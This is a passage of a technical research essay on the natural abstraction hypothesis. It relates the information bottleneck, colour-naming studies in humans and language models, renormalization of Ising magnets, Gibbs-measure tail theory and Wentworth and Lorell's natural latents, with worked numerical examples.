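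This partially supports claim 1a, that minds learn subsets of the same abstractions. The distribution P(Y | X) is the classical minimal sufficient statistic and is enough for every goal that concerns Y, so each observer with a unique best action needs some function of it. But this doesn't support claim 1b, that the useful abstractions form a roughly discrete set. An observer who acts when the probability of Y = 1 exceeds 0.5 can merge the two inputs in the example, while one who acts only when it exceeds 0.7 has to separate them. Every threshold between 0 and 1 has a different smallest summary, and which one an observer needs depends on how bad each of the two kinds of mistake is for that observer.

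Good performance also doesn't show that an observer has the smallest summary. Sevetlidis points out that a representation can carry extra information that its predictions never use. For example, a classifier that only needs to name a plant's genus might also encode its species. Two systems can therefore make identical predictions with quite different internal variables, unless some pressure to be economical removes the extra information. The uniqueness theorem for causal states also depends on the extra information being removed.

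Wentworth uses distance to settle the choice of target. Most observers are far from most things, so whatever their goals are, they can use only the information that reaches them. In the two-bit example, an observer one step away has good reason to track both A and B. At 20 steps, B carries about 0.0001 bits, and few observers would have reason to track it. These observers have different concepts, but the distant observer's concept is a function of the nearby observer's, and all of them keep A.

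## The information bottleneck

Ten steps along the two-bit chain, the fading bit B carries only 0.008 bits about the start, but an exact sufficient statistic still has to keep all of it. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, gave a rule for leaving such details out. They compute a summary T from X, possibly with some added noise. T has no other access to the target Y, so T, X and Y form a Markov chain. They choose the T that minimises

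I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y)

The first term is the number of bits that the summary T keeps about X, which should be small. The second term contains the number of bits that T carries about Y, which should be large. The number β sets how many extra bits about X are worth keeping to gain one bit about Y, so at β = 5 it is worth keeping up to five. T can't carry more information about Y than about X, so if β is 1 or less, the best summary is empty.

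Claude Shannon's older theory of lossy compression has a similar form, but its user must specify in advance how bad each kind of error is. Tishby and colleagues thought this amounted to choosing the relevant features by hand. Nobody can write down the right error measure for recorded speech, for example, because it depends on the listener's auditory system and the sounds they grew up with. A transcript is much easier to obtain. If Y is the transcript, everything in the recording that helps predict the words is relevant, but other features become relevant if Y is the speaker's identity.

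When X has finitely many values, an exact minimal sufficient statistic always exists, but it is often nearly as large as X. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of self-supervised learning, is therefore imprecise when it motivates the information bottleneck by saying that most distributions lack exact minimal sufficient statistics.

### Solving for the best summary

Minimising the objective leads to three equations that the best summary must satisfy together:

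P(t | x) = P(t) / Z(x, β) · 2^( −β · D( P(Y | x) ‖ P(Y | t) ) )

P(t) = Σₓ P(x) · P(t | x)

P(y | t) = Σₓ P(y | x) · P(t | x) · P(x) / P(t)

Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits. Under the first equation, x is likely to be assigned to a value t that is already common and gives nearly the same predictions about Y as x does. The other two equations give the frequency of each t and its predictions, once the assignments are known. The divergence comes out of the minimisation and is not an extra assumption.

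Each equation depends on the others, so Tishby and colleagues start from a guess and update the three in turn until they stop changing. The result may be only a local optimum, so two learners with the same data and β could end up with different summaries. Strouse and Schwab report in *The Deterministic Information Bottleneck* that this doesn't seem to happen in practice.

The first equation depends on x only through P(Y | x). If two values of X lead to the same predictions about Y, the bottleneck assigns them to each value of T with the same probabilities at every β, so T never keeps a distinction that the minimal sufficient statistic drops. As β grows, so does the penalty for assigning x to a value of T that gives different predictions, and in the limit x can only be assigned to values that give exactly the same ones. T then determines P(Y | x), and it keeps the least information about X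 when it keeps nothing else, so the bottleneck recovers the minimal sufficient statistic in this limit.

*Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) explains how the information bottleneck relates to causal states and to an earlier construction by the philosopher Wesley Salmon.

### The noisy pair of bits

For the noisy pair, the best summary T is always X with some extra noise. This follows from an inequality that Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv proved in 1973. If T differs from X with probability p, it differs from Y with probability 0.1 + 0.8p.

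| β | Chance that T differs from X | Bits about X | Bits about Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5625 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.81 | 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.696 | 0.407 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.998 | 0.531 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 0.531 |

A very noisy summary carries 0.64 bits about Y for each bit about X (0.64 is 0.8 squared), and less noisy summaries carry fewer bits about Y for each bit about X. So when β is below 1/0.64 = 1.5625, the best choice is to keep no information about X.

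We can check the second row of the table against the first equation. When X = 0, the predictions from X differ by 0.036 bits from the predictions from the matching value of T, and by 1.786 bits from those from the other value. Subtracting gives 1.75 bits, and 2 to the power of 1.81 × 1.75 is about 9. The odds of a match are therefore about nine to one, which agrees with the table.

The same calculation works for the two-bit chain. The permanent bit A is worth keeping as soon as β exceeds 1. The threshold for B is 1.5625 after one step, 9.3 after five and 87 after ten, so at β = 20 an observer keeps a noisy record of B after five steps but none after ten. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde, 2025) describes similar behaviour for Gaussian variables, where the summary gains one component at a time as its capacity passes successive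 thresholds. These thresholds solve the problem of keeping nearly useless details, but somebody still has to choose β.

### Why a bottleneck summary is not a natural latent

If we swap X and Y, so that T summarises Y and X is the target, the table stays the same but the summary ends up as Y instead of X. The two bits differ a tenth of the time, so an observer who summarised X and one who summarised Y would have different concepts.

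The definition of a natural latent treats all the observables alike and needs no target. To apply the bottleneck to a thousand patches of a gear, one must first choose which patches to summarise and which to predict. One solution, used by Wentworth, is to take everything far away as the target. Physicists have applied the bottleneck in much the same way, and causal modellers have built versions in which the summary T must preserve the effects of interventions.

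Tishby and colleagues also warn in a footnote that T is not a hidden variable in a model of the data. The bottleneck assumes the chain T – X – Y, with the summary T at one end, whereas a mediating latent Λ is in the middle, as in X – Λ – Y. At finite β, T usually does not mediate between X and Y.

The algebra is closer than all this suggests. We can measure the mediation error by I(X; Y | T) and the two redundancy errors by I(T; X | Y) and I(T; Y | X), as in the 2026 post on two classical answers. The last of these is zero for any bottleneck summary, because T learns about Y only through X. The chain rule then gives

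I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y) = I(T; X | Y) + (β − 1) · I(X; Y | T) − (β − 1) · I(X; Y)

The final term doesn't depend on T, so the bottleneck minimises a weighted sum of the mediation error and one redundancy error, while holding the other redundancy error at zero. In the noisy pair at β = 1.81, the mediation error and the remaining redundancy error are both 0.211 bits.

If X and Y have an exact natural latent, all these errors are zero for that latent, and it is an optimal summary for every β above 1, whichever variable we start from. The starting variable and the value of β matter only when no exact natural latent exists, which is usually the case with real data.

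### Deterministic, symmetric and multivariate versions

Strouse and Schwab changed the cost of the summary from I(X; T) to its entropy:

H(T) − β · I(T; Y)

They argued that I(X; T) measures the resources needed to communicate X, whereas people often care about those needed to store T, such as the number of neurons a memory needs, which the entropy H(T) measures. Tishby and colleagues had considered H(T) and said it was not normally the quantity to minimise. Neither quantity was the only possible choice. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a survey, notes that mutual information seems to have been chosen on intuitive grounds, and that it was linked to a well-defined coding problem only later.

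The two compression terms differ by H(T | X), the randomness in the summary, which the original method doesn't penalize. Penalizing it removes the randomness, so each x is assigned to a single t. On random test distributions, Strouse and Schwab found that their method did about as well as the original on the original objective and much better on the new one, and that it ran 10 to 100 times faster.

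Lang, Jenner and Chan likened this variant to Wentworth's work, and the mathematics is similar too. Repeating the algebra above with H(T) gives H(T | Y) instead of I(T; X | Y). H(T | Y) is the uncertainty about the summary that remains when only Y is known, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use it to measure redundancy.

But the deterministic bottleneck still compresses only one of the two variables. For the noisy pair, compressing X gives either a constant, for which the objective is 0, or X itself, for which it is 1 − 0.531β. The minimum switches from the constant to X at β = 1.88. Compressing Y gives a switch from a constant to Y at the same point, so above it the two results still differ.

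In 2001 Nir Friedman, Noam Slonim and colleagues extended the bottleneck to several variables and several summaries. Their symmetric version compresses X into T₁ and Y into T₂, and makes each summary the target of the other:

I(X; T₁) + I(Y; T₂) − β · I(T₁; T₂)

X and Y have equal status, so there is no need to choose one as the target. For the noisy pair, however, T₁ approaches X and T₂ approaches Y as β grows, which gives two summaries that differ a tenth of the time instead of a single shared latent.

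Their general version comes much closer. The user draws one diagram to show which variables a summary may depend on, and another to show which variables it should make independent. Suppose a single T may depend on both X and Y and should make them independent of each other. Up to a constant, the objective is then

I(T; X, Y) + γ · I(X; Y | T)

where γ plays the part of β. Up to another constant, this equals the sum of both redundancy errors plus γ − 1 times the mediation error. An exact natural latent, where one exists, minimises it for every γ above 1.

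About two decades before Wentworth and Lorell defined natural latents, the bottleneck literature had an objective whose ideal solutions are natural latents, at least for two observables and one measure of redundancy. Friedman, Slonim and colleagues used the framework mainly to design clustering algorithms that summarize a given data set well, so they had no particular reason to ask when two agents' summaries must be functions of each other. *Partial information decomposition* (2024) formulates redundancy itself as a bottleneck, but it concerns redundant information about a chosen target.

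### Colour names across languages

The bottleneck has its own account of why different minds share concepts, and researchers have tested that account most thoroughly on colour words. Languages in the World Color Survey have about 3 to 17 colour categories. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, argued that these systems are all nearly optimal bottleneck summaries, and that much of the variation between them comes from small differences in β.

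Speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips for the survey, and the researchers added data from American English. In their model, a speaker has a blurred impression M of a chip and chooses a word W, from which a listener tries to reconstruct the impression. The blur is a bell curve in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look. The complexity of a vocabulary is I(M; W), and its accuracy is the information that W carries about the colour the speaker has in mind.

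For each language, they found the β at which it came closest to the theoretical optimum. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018), a shorter account of the work by Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, reports that languages fell 0.18 bits short of the optimum on average. Their categories differed from those of the matching optimal system by 0.18, on a scale where 0 means identical. A rival model that measured complexity by the number of common colour terms scored 0.70 and 0.47 on the same two measures. At low β, the optimal system has one word for everything, and it splits into more categories at a series of thresholds as β rises.

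If this is right, people with the same colour vision, needs and β should have the same colour categories. This claim is much more conditional than the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is supposed to cover minds with different senses and goals.

If two speakers differ only in β, the one with more colour words might be able to reconstruct the other's categories by merging or blurring their own. In *Structure and Information Parsimony*, Charvin (2026) studied whether a coarser bottleneck summary can always be obtained from a finer one in this way. It can't always, but in numerical experiments on artificial examples the failures were generally mild, and they were smallest near the thresholds where the summary changes its structure. This gives approximate support to claim 1a, that minds learn subsets of the same abstractions, for minds that already share a target.

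The colour model also requires an estimate of how often people talk about each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues derived one from the naming data and averaged it over languages, which risks circularity. They reduced this risk by making the estimate from some languages and testing the model on others, and the figures above come from that test. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) argues that colour vision and communicative need both shape the categories.

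The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors explains colour categories differently. He thinks natural concepts are convex regions of a mental space, which means any colour between two reds is also red. Since optimal colour systems are mostly convex, the apparent efficiency of real ones could be a by-product of convexity. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, generated 971,525 perfectly convex colour systems and found that many were very inefficient. They also made 39 variants of each real system by shifting it around the hue circle. They found that 93% of the real systems were more efficient than all their variants, but only 13% were more convex than all of them.

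Efficient categories don't have to be convex either. If a walker only needs to tell a friend whether to go straight (forwards or backwards) or turn (left or right), each of the two best categories contains a pair of opposite directions.

Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity*, avoided the shifting method because it can distort the shapes of categories in CIELAB. They instead shuffled the words of real and optimal systems and found a correlation of only 0.30 between efficiency and convexity for colour. In small artificial worlds, the correlation ranged from 0.96 to −0.95. The most important factor was how the need to communicate was spread over the possible meanings.

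This dependence on need matters more for natural abstractions than the dispute about convexity does. Imel and Zaslavsky cite evidence that languages in cold regions are less likely to use one word for both ice and snow. On the bottleneck account, agents with identical senses can have good reason to divide the same world differently if their needs differ.

Zaslavsky and colleagues averaged over all the speakers of a language, but individual speakers can differ a great deal, so the average may describe a system that no single speaker has. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports a study of Hadza speakers who were shown 23 coloured tiles. The average person named only about half of them, and the average tile received eight different names. No individual had all the universal colour categories found in other languages, but 74% of the groups of tiles that a person called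 by the same name fell within a single universal category. Still, claim 1a predicts roughly this pattern, in which people have different but mostly compatible parts of a common set.

### Colour names in machines

All these speakers have human eyes, so their agreement is weak evidence about minds in general. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play a game in which they had to communicate about colours. The networks developed vocabularies that balanced accuracy and complexity in a way very similar to human languages. The researchers concluded that efficient colour naming doesn't require human biology, though the result depended on the networks using discrete symbols.

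Artificial agents' inputs can still reflect human biology. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, gave their agents colours in CIELAB coordinates, which are modelled on human colour vision, with sampling frequencies taken from the human study. Agreement under these conditions is evidence that different learners compress the same perceptual space in similar ways, but it doesn't show that they would arrive at that space by themselves.

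Language models are a more interesting case, since nobody trains them on the bottleneck objective. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, asked 39 models from six families to name the 330 chips in English. They gave the colours either as images or as sRGB values, the red, green and blue numbers that computers use. Many models had a simpler colour system than English speakers do. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally did better. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to English, but Llama 3.3 did poorly despite its 70 billion parameters. Two models produced categories that looked more like those of little-documented languages in the survey.

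A model could do well at this by repeating what people have written about colours. To test for a deeper preference, the researchers adapted an experiment with human participants. In that experiment, one person learns made-up words for some of the chips and then labels all 330. The next person learns from a sample of those labels, and so on for thirteen generations. The assignment of words to chips starts out random and becomes more orderly. In *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression*, Imel, Culbertson and colleagues attribute such changes in human experiments to a drive for efficient compression.

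Learning of this kind may only partly explain human languages. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, simulated the process with neural networks. Efficient, human-like colour systems emerged most clearly when the networks had to communicate as well as learn, and less clearly with either alone.

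Imel and Zaslavsky ran the chains with four language models, describing the chips only as items with numerical features. All four moved towards efficient systems within about four generations, but only Gemini 2.0 covered the human range of complexity. The others ended up with systems that made few distinctions. When the researchers shifted the final systems around the hue circle, efficiency clearly fell for Gemini, but the results for the other three were less conclusive. With 14 words, the prompt had to contain 84 examples, and most models collapsed to very simple systems immediately. This may reflect a weakness at learning from long prompts more than a preference about colour. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence about current systems.

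A system can also compress better than people do without having their concepts. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) reports that the clusters language models form score as more efficient than human categories on a related trade-off between compression and meaning.

In Imel and Zaslavsky's study, every model, including the best ones, had trouble matching English colour naming when given colours in CIELAB coordinates instead of sRGB. The two formats carry the same information, and distances in CIELAB match human perception, so a learner that simply compressed the numbers should have found CIELAB easier. But sRGB codes are all over the web, often next to colour names. Format also mattered when Gemini categorised circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. It struggled with the circles as pairs of numbers, and formed orderly categories only when it saw pictures. At least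 part of the models' agreement with people about colour therefore seems to come from human data that had already linked these inputs to human categories.

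## Renormalization and information that survives at a distance

The bottleneck needs a target, and the standard one in physics is whatever happens far away. Since the 1960s, physicists have used renormalization, which repeatedly replaces a system's fine detail with coarser variables, to see which properties survive at large scale.

### A chain of magnets

The Ising model is the standard simplified magnet. Each site has a spin xᵢ, which is +1 or −1, and neighbouring spins tend to agree. For spins in a line, the probability of a configuration is

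P(x) = (1/Z) · exp( K · Σ xᵢ xᵢ₊₁ )

Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and K is how strongly neighbouring spins tend to agree, which increases as the magnet cools. The average product of two neighbouring spins is tanh K. At K = 1 this is 0.76, so neighbours agree 88% of the time.

To coarsen the chain, we sum over both values of every second spin. Suppose a removed spin has neighbours a and b. Its two values contribute a total weight of

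exp(K(a + b)) + exp(−K(a + b))

This is 2 cosh 2K if a and b agree and 2 if they differ, so agreement is favoured by a factor of cosh 2K. In an Ising chain with strength K′, the factor for two neighbours is exp(2K′). The remaining spins therefore form another Ising chain, with

K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K, or equivalently tanh K′ = tanh² K

Starting from K = 1, successive steps reduce K to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. The same calculation applies to noisy copying. The Markov chain X → Y → Z, in which each copy has a 0.1 chance of error, is a stretch of Ising chain with tanh K = 0.8. Removing Y leaves a correlation of 0.64 between X and Z.

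Spins n sites apart have a correlation of tanhⁿ K. At K = 1, spins ten sites apart have a correlation of about 0.066 and share about 0.003 bits of information. Coarsening leaves only K = 0 and infinite K unchanged, so at any temperature above absolute zero, the information two spins share falls toward zero as the distance between them grows.

*Information Theory and Renormalization Group Flows* (Apenko, 2009) measures the information lost in one step by the entropy of the removed variables given the ones that remain. At K = 1, the loss is 0.31 bits for each removed spin. The entropy per remaining spin rises from 0.53 to 0.74 bits because the remaining spins are less alike. Apenko showed that for certain transformations of this kind, the entropy per site must keep rising, so the process can't return to where it began.

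On a square lattice, by contrast, where each spin has four neighbours, most spins in a large magnet line up when K is above about 0.44. Without an outside field, they are equally likely to line up in either direction. An exact formula that C. N. Yang published in 1952 implies that at K = 1 about 99.96% of them point in the majority direction. For an observer who doesn't know that direction, any two spins then share at least 0.99 bits, however far apart they are.

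The overall direction is an approximate natural latent of distant spins. One spin leaves only 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the direction, and a large block leaves almost none. Once the direction is known, distant spins are almost independent. In the one-dimensional chain, by contrast, spins ten sites apart share so little information that a constant is a good natural latent, with a mediation error of 0.003 bits.

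### Summaries of a block

Wentworth titled one of his talks *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. He takes a chunk of the world, sets aside a neighbourhood around it, and looks for a summary of the chunk that keeps everything relevant to anything outside that neighbourhood. He argued that such summaries must often be small for science to work as it does. Otherwise, presumably, an experimenter would have to control for countless details of distant objects. This is a good reason to expect small summaries, but it doesn't provide a way to find them.

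Physicists had already worked on nearly the same problem. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, divided a lattice into a block V, a buffer around it, and the environment E beyond the buffer. They chose the coarse variable H, a possibly noisy function of the block, to maximise I(H; E). The buffer, like Wentworth's neighbourhood, excludes information that is only relevant nearby. But they fixed the number of coarse variables in advance, so H is the best summary of a given size, whereas Wentworth's summary has to keep everything relevant.

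They trained neural networks to find H from samples alone. For blocks of four spins on the square lattice, the network gave all four equal weight, so it reproduced the "block spin" that Leo Kadanoff introduced in 1966. They then coarsened a lattice of 128 by 128 spins up to four times and used the results to locate the critical temperature, at which the spins begin to line up, to within 1%. They also estimated the exponent that describes how the range of correlations grows near that temperature. Their estimate was 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1.

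Koch-Janusz and Ringel's other, harder test used the dimer model, in which every site on a lattice is paired with exactly one of its neighbours. The right coarse variables for this model behave like electric fields and look nothing like pairs of sites. The network learned them without any prior information about this connection. When the researchers added pairs of spins that fluctuated together but had no effect on the dimers, the network's variables left them out. These results are impressive, but physicists had already solved both of the models tested.

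Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues proved a more general result in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018). Suppose each block's coarse variable keeps all the block's information about everything beyond the adjacent blocks. In one dimension, the coarse variables far to the left of a block are then independent of those far to its right, given the block's own coarse variable. Coarsening therefore doesn't increase the range of the interactions. They extended the result to higher dimensions under mild assumptions.

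This independence is a form of mediation. But the theorem has no counterpart to redundancy, because each block has its own coarse variable, and those of distant blocks needn't agree. They agree in the ordered square lattice but hardly at all in the chain at K = 1.

The theorem's assumption is also hard to satisfy. In the chain, a block's two end spins contain all the information the block has about the outside. A perfect summary of a thousand spins therefore needs only two bits, but one spin can't hold them. Lenggenhager and colleagues compared ways to represent a block of two spins with one, at K = 0.1. Keeping one of the spins and dropping the other preserved the most information and created no longer-range interactions. Taking the majority, with a random choice for ties, preserved the least. On the square lattice, by contrast, dropping spins creates long-range interactions, and the numerical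 search favours the majority. So even for magnets, the best coarse variable depends on the system and on the form allowed for the summary.

### Relevant operators

Physicists had their own meaning for "relevant" long before the information bottleneck. They apply the word to operators, which are quantities that can be computed from a small patch, such as a spin or the energy of a pair of neighbours. The more slowly an operator's correlations fade with distance, the more relevant it is to large-scale behaviour. In the square lattice at its critical temperature, the correlation between two spins falls with distance r as r^(−1/4), while the correlation between two local energies falls as r^(−2). If the distance grows a hundredfold, the spin correlation falls by a factor of about 3 and the energy correlation by a factor of 10,000.

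Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, connected this notion to the bottleneck. They studied systems with short-range interactions on a long cylinder, with a block at one place, the environment at another and a thick buffer between them. They proved that, when the buffer is thick enough, the best bottleneck summary depends on the block only through its most relevant operator. As with the noisy pair of bits, the summary stays empty until β passes a threshold, which is approximately

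β = 1/ε²

where ε measures how much of the most slowly fading correlation survives across the buffer. In the one-dimensional chain, ε is simply the correlation between the spins on either side. For spins ten sites apart at K = 1, the threshold is about 230. The same rule gives the 1.5625 for the noisy pair of bits and the 87 for the fading bit after ten steps.

Gordon and colleagues checked the prediction numerically for the square lattice at its critical temperature, on a cylinder with a circumference of only three sites. The summary was pure noise up to the predicted threshold. Above the threshold, it depended on the magnetisation at the edge of the block. Their general solution covers strong compression, where the summary keeps only one feature. They report that the later thresholds can also be calculated for a Gaussian model.

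For these systems, the physicists' object is very close to Wentworth's, and their theorem is more informative than the telephone theorem because it specifies which variable survives longest and how much compression it takes to remove that variable. But their theorem relies on a detailed theory of critical magnets, and nobody has a comparable theory for pencils or trees.

### Resampling

In the telephone theorem, the summary depends on which sequence of layers one follows away from the starting point. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth tried to remove this dependence by defining redundant information as whatever remains after resampling the variables one at a time, indefinitely.

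A coin and a perfect written record of how it landed keep their shared information forever, because each can be restored from the other. The noisy pair of bits soon loses its information, but many noisy copies lose it much more slowly. In Wentworth's example, n people measure a stick, each with an error of standard deviation σ. In each round, we redraw the length from the measurements, then redraw all the measurements from the new length. This moves the average by roughly σ/√n. With a million measurements and an error of 1 mm, the average drifts by about 0.014 mm in 100 rounds and about 1 mm in half a million. Whether the length survives depends on whether the number of measurements or the number of rounds goes to infinity first. Wentworth said he was mostly ignoring these subtleties and hoping that a mathematician would clean them up.

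His main theorem concerns an infinite system in which each variable interacts directly only with its neighbours. Let F be all the information about the starting state that survives however long we resample the variables. Given F, variables far apart are independent, whichever sequence of layers we use to define "far". This is because information that travels arbitrarily far must be computable from each of many separate layers. Resampling one variable therefore can't destroy it, so F must contain it.

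Wentworth wrote that it was "now basically proven" that much lower-dimensional summaries exist at a distance, although he noted that he hadn't yet dealt with their dimension. When Lang, Jenner and Chan objected, he agreed that he had been overexcited and claimed too much.

The definition also depends on how we divide the world into variables. We could describe the one-dimensional chain by its first spin and a list of whether each pair of neighbours agrees. These variables are all independent, so no information is redundant, although neighbouring spins in the original description share 0.47 bits at K = 1. On the square lattice, the same change would make the overall direction depend on one reference spin. Lang, Jenner and Chan made this point with two particles, which can be described by their positions or by their centre of mass and separation.

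Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics strongly favours some ways of dividing up the world. His reply works fairly well for the magnet, because in the new description we can work out a distant spin only by combining every agreement that lies between it and the reference spin. It is less convincing for the particles, because the centre of mass is an ordinary variable in physics.

### Pure phases and the far tail

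In the late 1960s, Roland Dobrushin, Oscar Lanford and David Ruelle developed a theory of infinite systems that contains most of the resampling theorem. A Gibbs measure is a probability distribution over infinite configurations in which every finite region has the correct distribution given everything outside it. On the square lattice at K = 1, one Gibbs measure has most spins pointing up and another has most pointing down. Mixtures of the two are also Gibbs measures. A Gibbs measure that isn't a mixture of others is called a pure phase.

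The theory also uses the tail, which consists of all the facts about a configuration that don't depend on any finite set of spins. The overall direction of an infinite magnet is one of them. *Phase transition and percolation in Gibbsian particle models* sets out the central theorem:

- A Gibbs measure is a pure phase exactly when every quantity in the tail has a fixed value.
- Two different pure phases always differ in the tail.
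- Every mixture breaks up into pure phases in exactly one way.

*Introduction to (generalized) Gibbs measures* (2007) derives the decomposition into pure phases by conditioning on the tail. The review *The Ising model* (2025) explains that a fixed tail is equivalent, in a suitable sense, to correlations that decay with distance. So once we know the tail, we know which pure phase the system is in, and within that phase distant regions are nearly independent. This is Wentworth's theorem with the tail in place of F.

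The quantities that survive resampling are often the same as those in the tail. Macroscopic quantities belong to the tail because "they are not altered by finitely many spin flips", in the words of *A-localized states for clock models on trees and their extremal decomposition* (2024). Redrawing one spin changes at most that spin, so everything in the tail survives it. The converse holds if each spin can take either value whatever the others are, as in the Ising model. A quantity that survives every redraw then can't depend on any one spin, or on any finite number of them, so it belongs to the tail. For such systems, the resampling theorem follows from results Lanford and Ruelle published in 1969.

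F and the tail can differ when the variables obey exact rules. In the dimer model, the other links always determine whether two neighbouring sites are paired. Redrawing one link at a time therefore never changes anything, and every detail counts as redundant, including the details that Koch-Janusz and Ringel's network learned to ignore. Wentworth has since suggested redrawing small groups of variables together, which helps here because redrawing the four links around a square can turn two parallel dimers by 90 degrees.

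The older theory also shows that information that survives at infinity need not be a useful concept. *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* points out that the tail includes quantities that experimenters could hardly measure. The tail can also be large. On the square lattice it amounts to at most one bit, but for some magnets on branching trees, a single Gibbs measure breaks up into uncountably many "glassy" pure phases.

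The tail also carries information only for someone who doesn't already know it. According to *Phase transition and percolation in Gibbsian particle models*, any configuration found in nature belongs to a pure phase, and a mixture describes the experimenter's uncertainty. If we already know that the magnet points up, its direction is a constant, and distant regions share almost no information. In a comment on *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Leon Lang similarly worried that because resampling uses somebody's probabilities, the resulting abstractions may depend on the observer. Wentworth told another commenter that he was working with a "God's eye" model of the world, and that he expected agents inside it to be able to measure only its natural abstractions. That expectation is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, so it can't be used to support the hypothesis.

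### Only finitely many windows

In his 2023 review, *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, Soares describes questioning Wentworth at length about the resampling theorem. He offered a counterexample that repeated one variable. Wentworth answered that the variables had to be distinct, which meant that the theorem needed infinitely many of them. Soares then found an infinite example in which the mutual information wasn't the limit of its values in larger and larger finite systems. He also objected that "There are only finitely many windows" and asked how the theorem could tell him anything about them.

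Soares complained that Wentworth's theorem holds at infinity but gives no interesting result for any finite system. Physicists often have the opposite problem, with equations that work well for finite systems and break down at infinity. In a finite system where every configuration is possible, resampling eventually erases everything, so F is empty. Wentworth later conceded that he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be.

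The magnet suggests a partial answer. In a finite square lattice at K = 1, resampling eventually reverses the overall direction, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the width of the lattice. Most details of individual spins disappear within a few rounds. For a large magnet, the two timescales are so far apart that we can say the direction survives without taking an infinite limit. Nobody has shown that such a gap exists for windows.

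In 2023 Wentworth proved an exact result for finite systems. The resampling starts from a typical state and runs for T steps, each of which redraws only variables that aren't neighbours. Given the starting state, any two regions of the final state at least 2T links apart are independent, because influence spreads by at most one link per step and so no redraw could have affected both. But the starting state is as large as the system, so the result doesn't provide a compact summary.

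Natural latents are a better reply because their definition needs only two variables and allows for errors, with bounds on how those errors affect the theorems. For a finite magnet, we can split the lattice into distant blocks and measure in bits how well the overall direction satisfies mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell still use a form of resampling to find natural latents, but it redraws each variable only once, so it needs no infinite limit.

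This answers the mathematical objection, but not Soares's other objection, which is about where the variables come from. If the concept of a window is whatever we could work out about one window from all the others, we must already know which things are windows. Lang made the same point about pencils. The problem doesn't arise for the magnet, because its sites are given in advance.

### What physicists claim about minds

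Physicists claim a kind of universality in which materials with different microscopic details can behave in the same way at large scale. The natural abstraction hypothesis is instead about minds, and nothing in the physics papers requires other minds to use the variables that renormalization picks out. *Exact Renormalization Groups as a form of Entropic Dynamics* (2017) describes the goal of renormalization as selecting the variables that best capture information about long-distance behaviour. Gordon and colleagues write that relevant features are "only meaningfully defined relative to the task at hand".

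Many human goals also have little to do with distance. One commenter on *Abstractions as Redundant Information* pointed out that "it is nighttime" and "illegal" are useful ideas that don't really have a location.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel come close to making a claim about learners. They hoped that networks like theirs could extract physical concepts from data and teach physicists something about the structure of a system. But they had trained their network to capture information about distant regions. A standard network trained only to reproduce the dimer samples learned entirely different features, which did not include the electric fields that their network had found.

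## Natural latents, two-way sufficiency and common information

Wentworth and Lorell's main results about natural latents follow from a theorem that applies the two conditions to different variables, with one variable mediating between the observables and another redundant across them.

### Any mediator determines any redundant variable

Suppose a dealer tosses a coin to choose between red-backed and blue-backed playing cards, shuffles two packs of that colour, and deals Alice a card from one and Bob a card from the other. The colour is redundant, because Alice and Bob can each see it on their own card. The dealer also keeps notes that mediate between the cards, meaning that someone who has read them learns nothing more about Bob's card from seeing Alice's. The notes must reveal the colour, because otherwise Alice's card would still help to predict the colour of Bob's.

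Let Λ be any mediator and R any redundant variable, so that R = f(X) = g(Y). Given Λ, X and Y are independent, so f(X) and g(Y) are too. Since both equal R, R is independent of itself given Λ. This is possible only if R is constant for each value of Λ, so Λ determines R.

When the conditions hold only roughly, the remaining uncertainty about R is at most the sum of the errors:

H(R | Λ) ≤ I(X; Y | Λ) + H(R | X) + H(R | Y)

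To derive this, we split the uncertainty into the part that X would remove and the part that would still remain:

H(R | Λ) = I(R; X | Λ) + H(R | X, Λ)

The last term is at most H(R | X), because extra knowledge never increases average uncertainty. For the other term, adding Y to R can only increase the information about X, so the chain rule gives

I(R; X | Λ) ≤ I(X; Y | Λ) + I(X; R | Y, Λ)

and the last term here is at most H(R | Y).

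*Natural Latents* gives the bound as the mediation error plus twice the larger redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams of which variables depend on which, using rules that limit how many bits of error each change to a diagram can add. They illustrate it with the two runs of 1,000 coin tosses, where R is whether the first run came up mostly heads and Λ is the coin's bias. The bias mediates exactly, the first run determines R, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R, as found earlier, so the bound is about 0.12 bits. Adding the two redundancy errors instead of doubling the larger one, which the paper leaves as an exercise, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about R given the bias is about 0.041 bits, so both bounds are fairly close.

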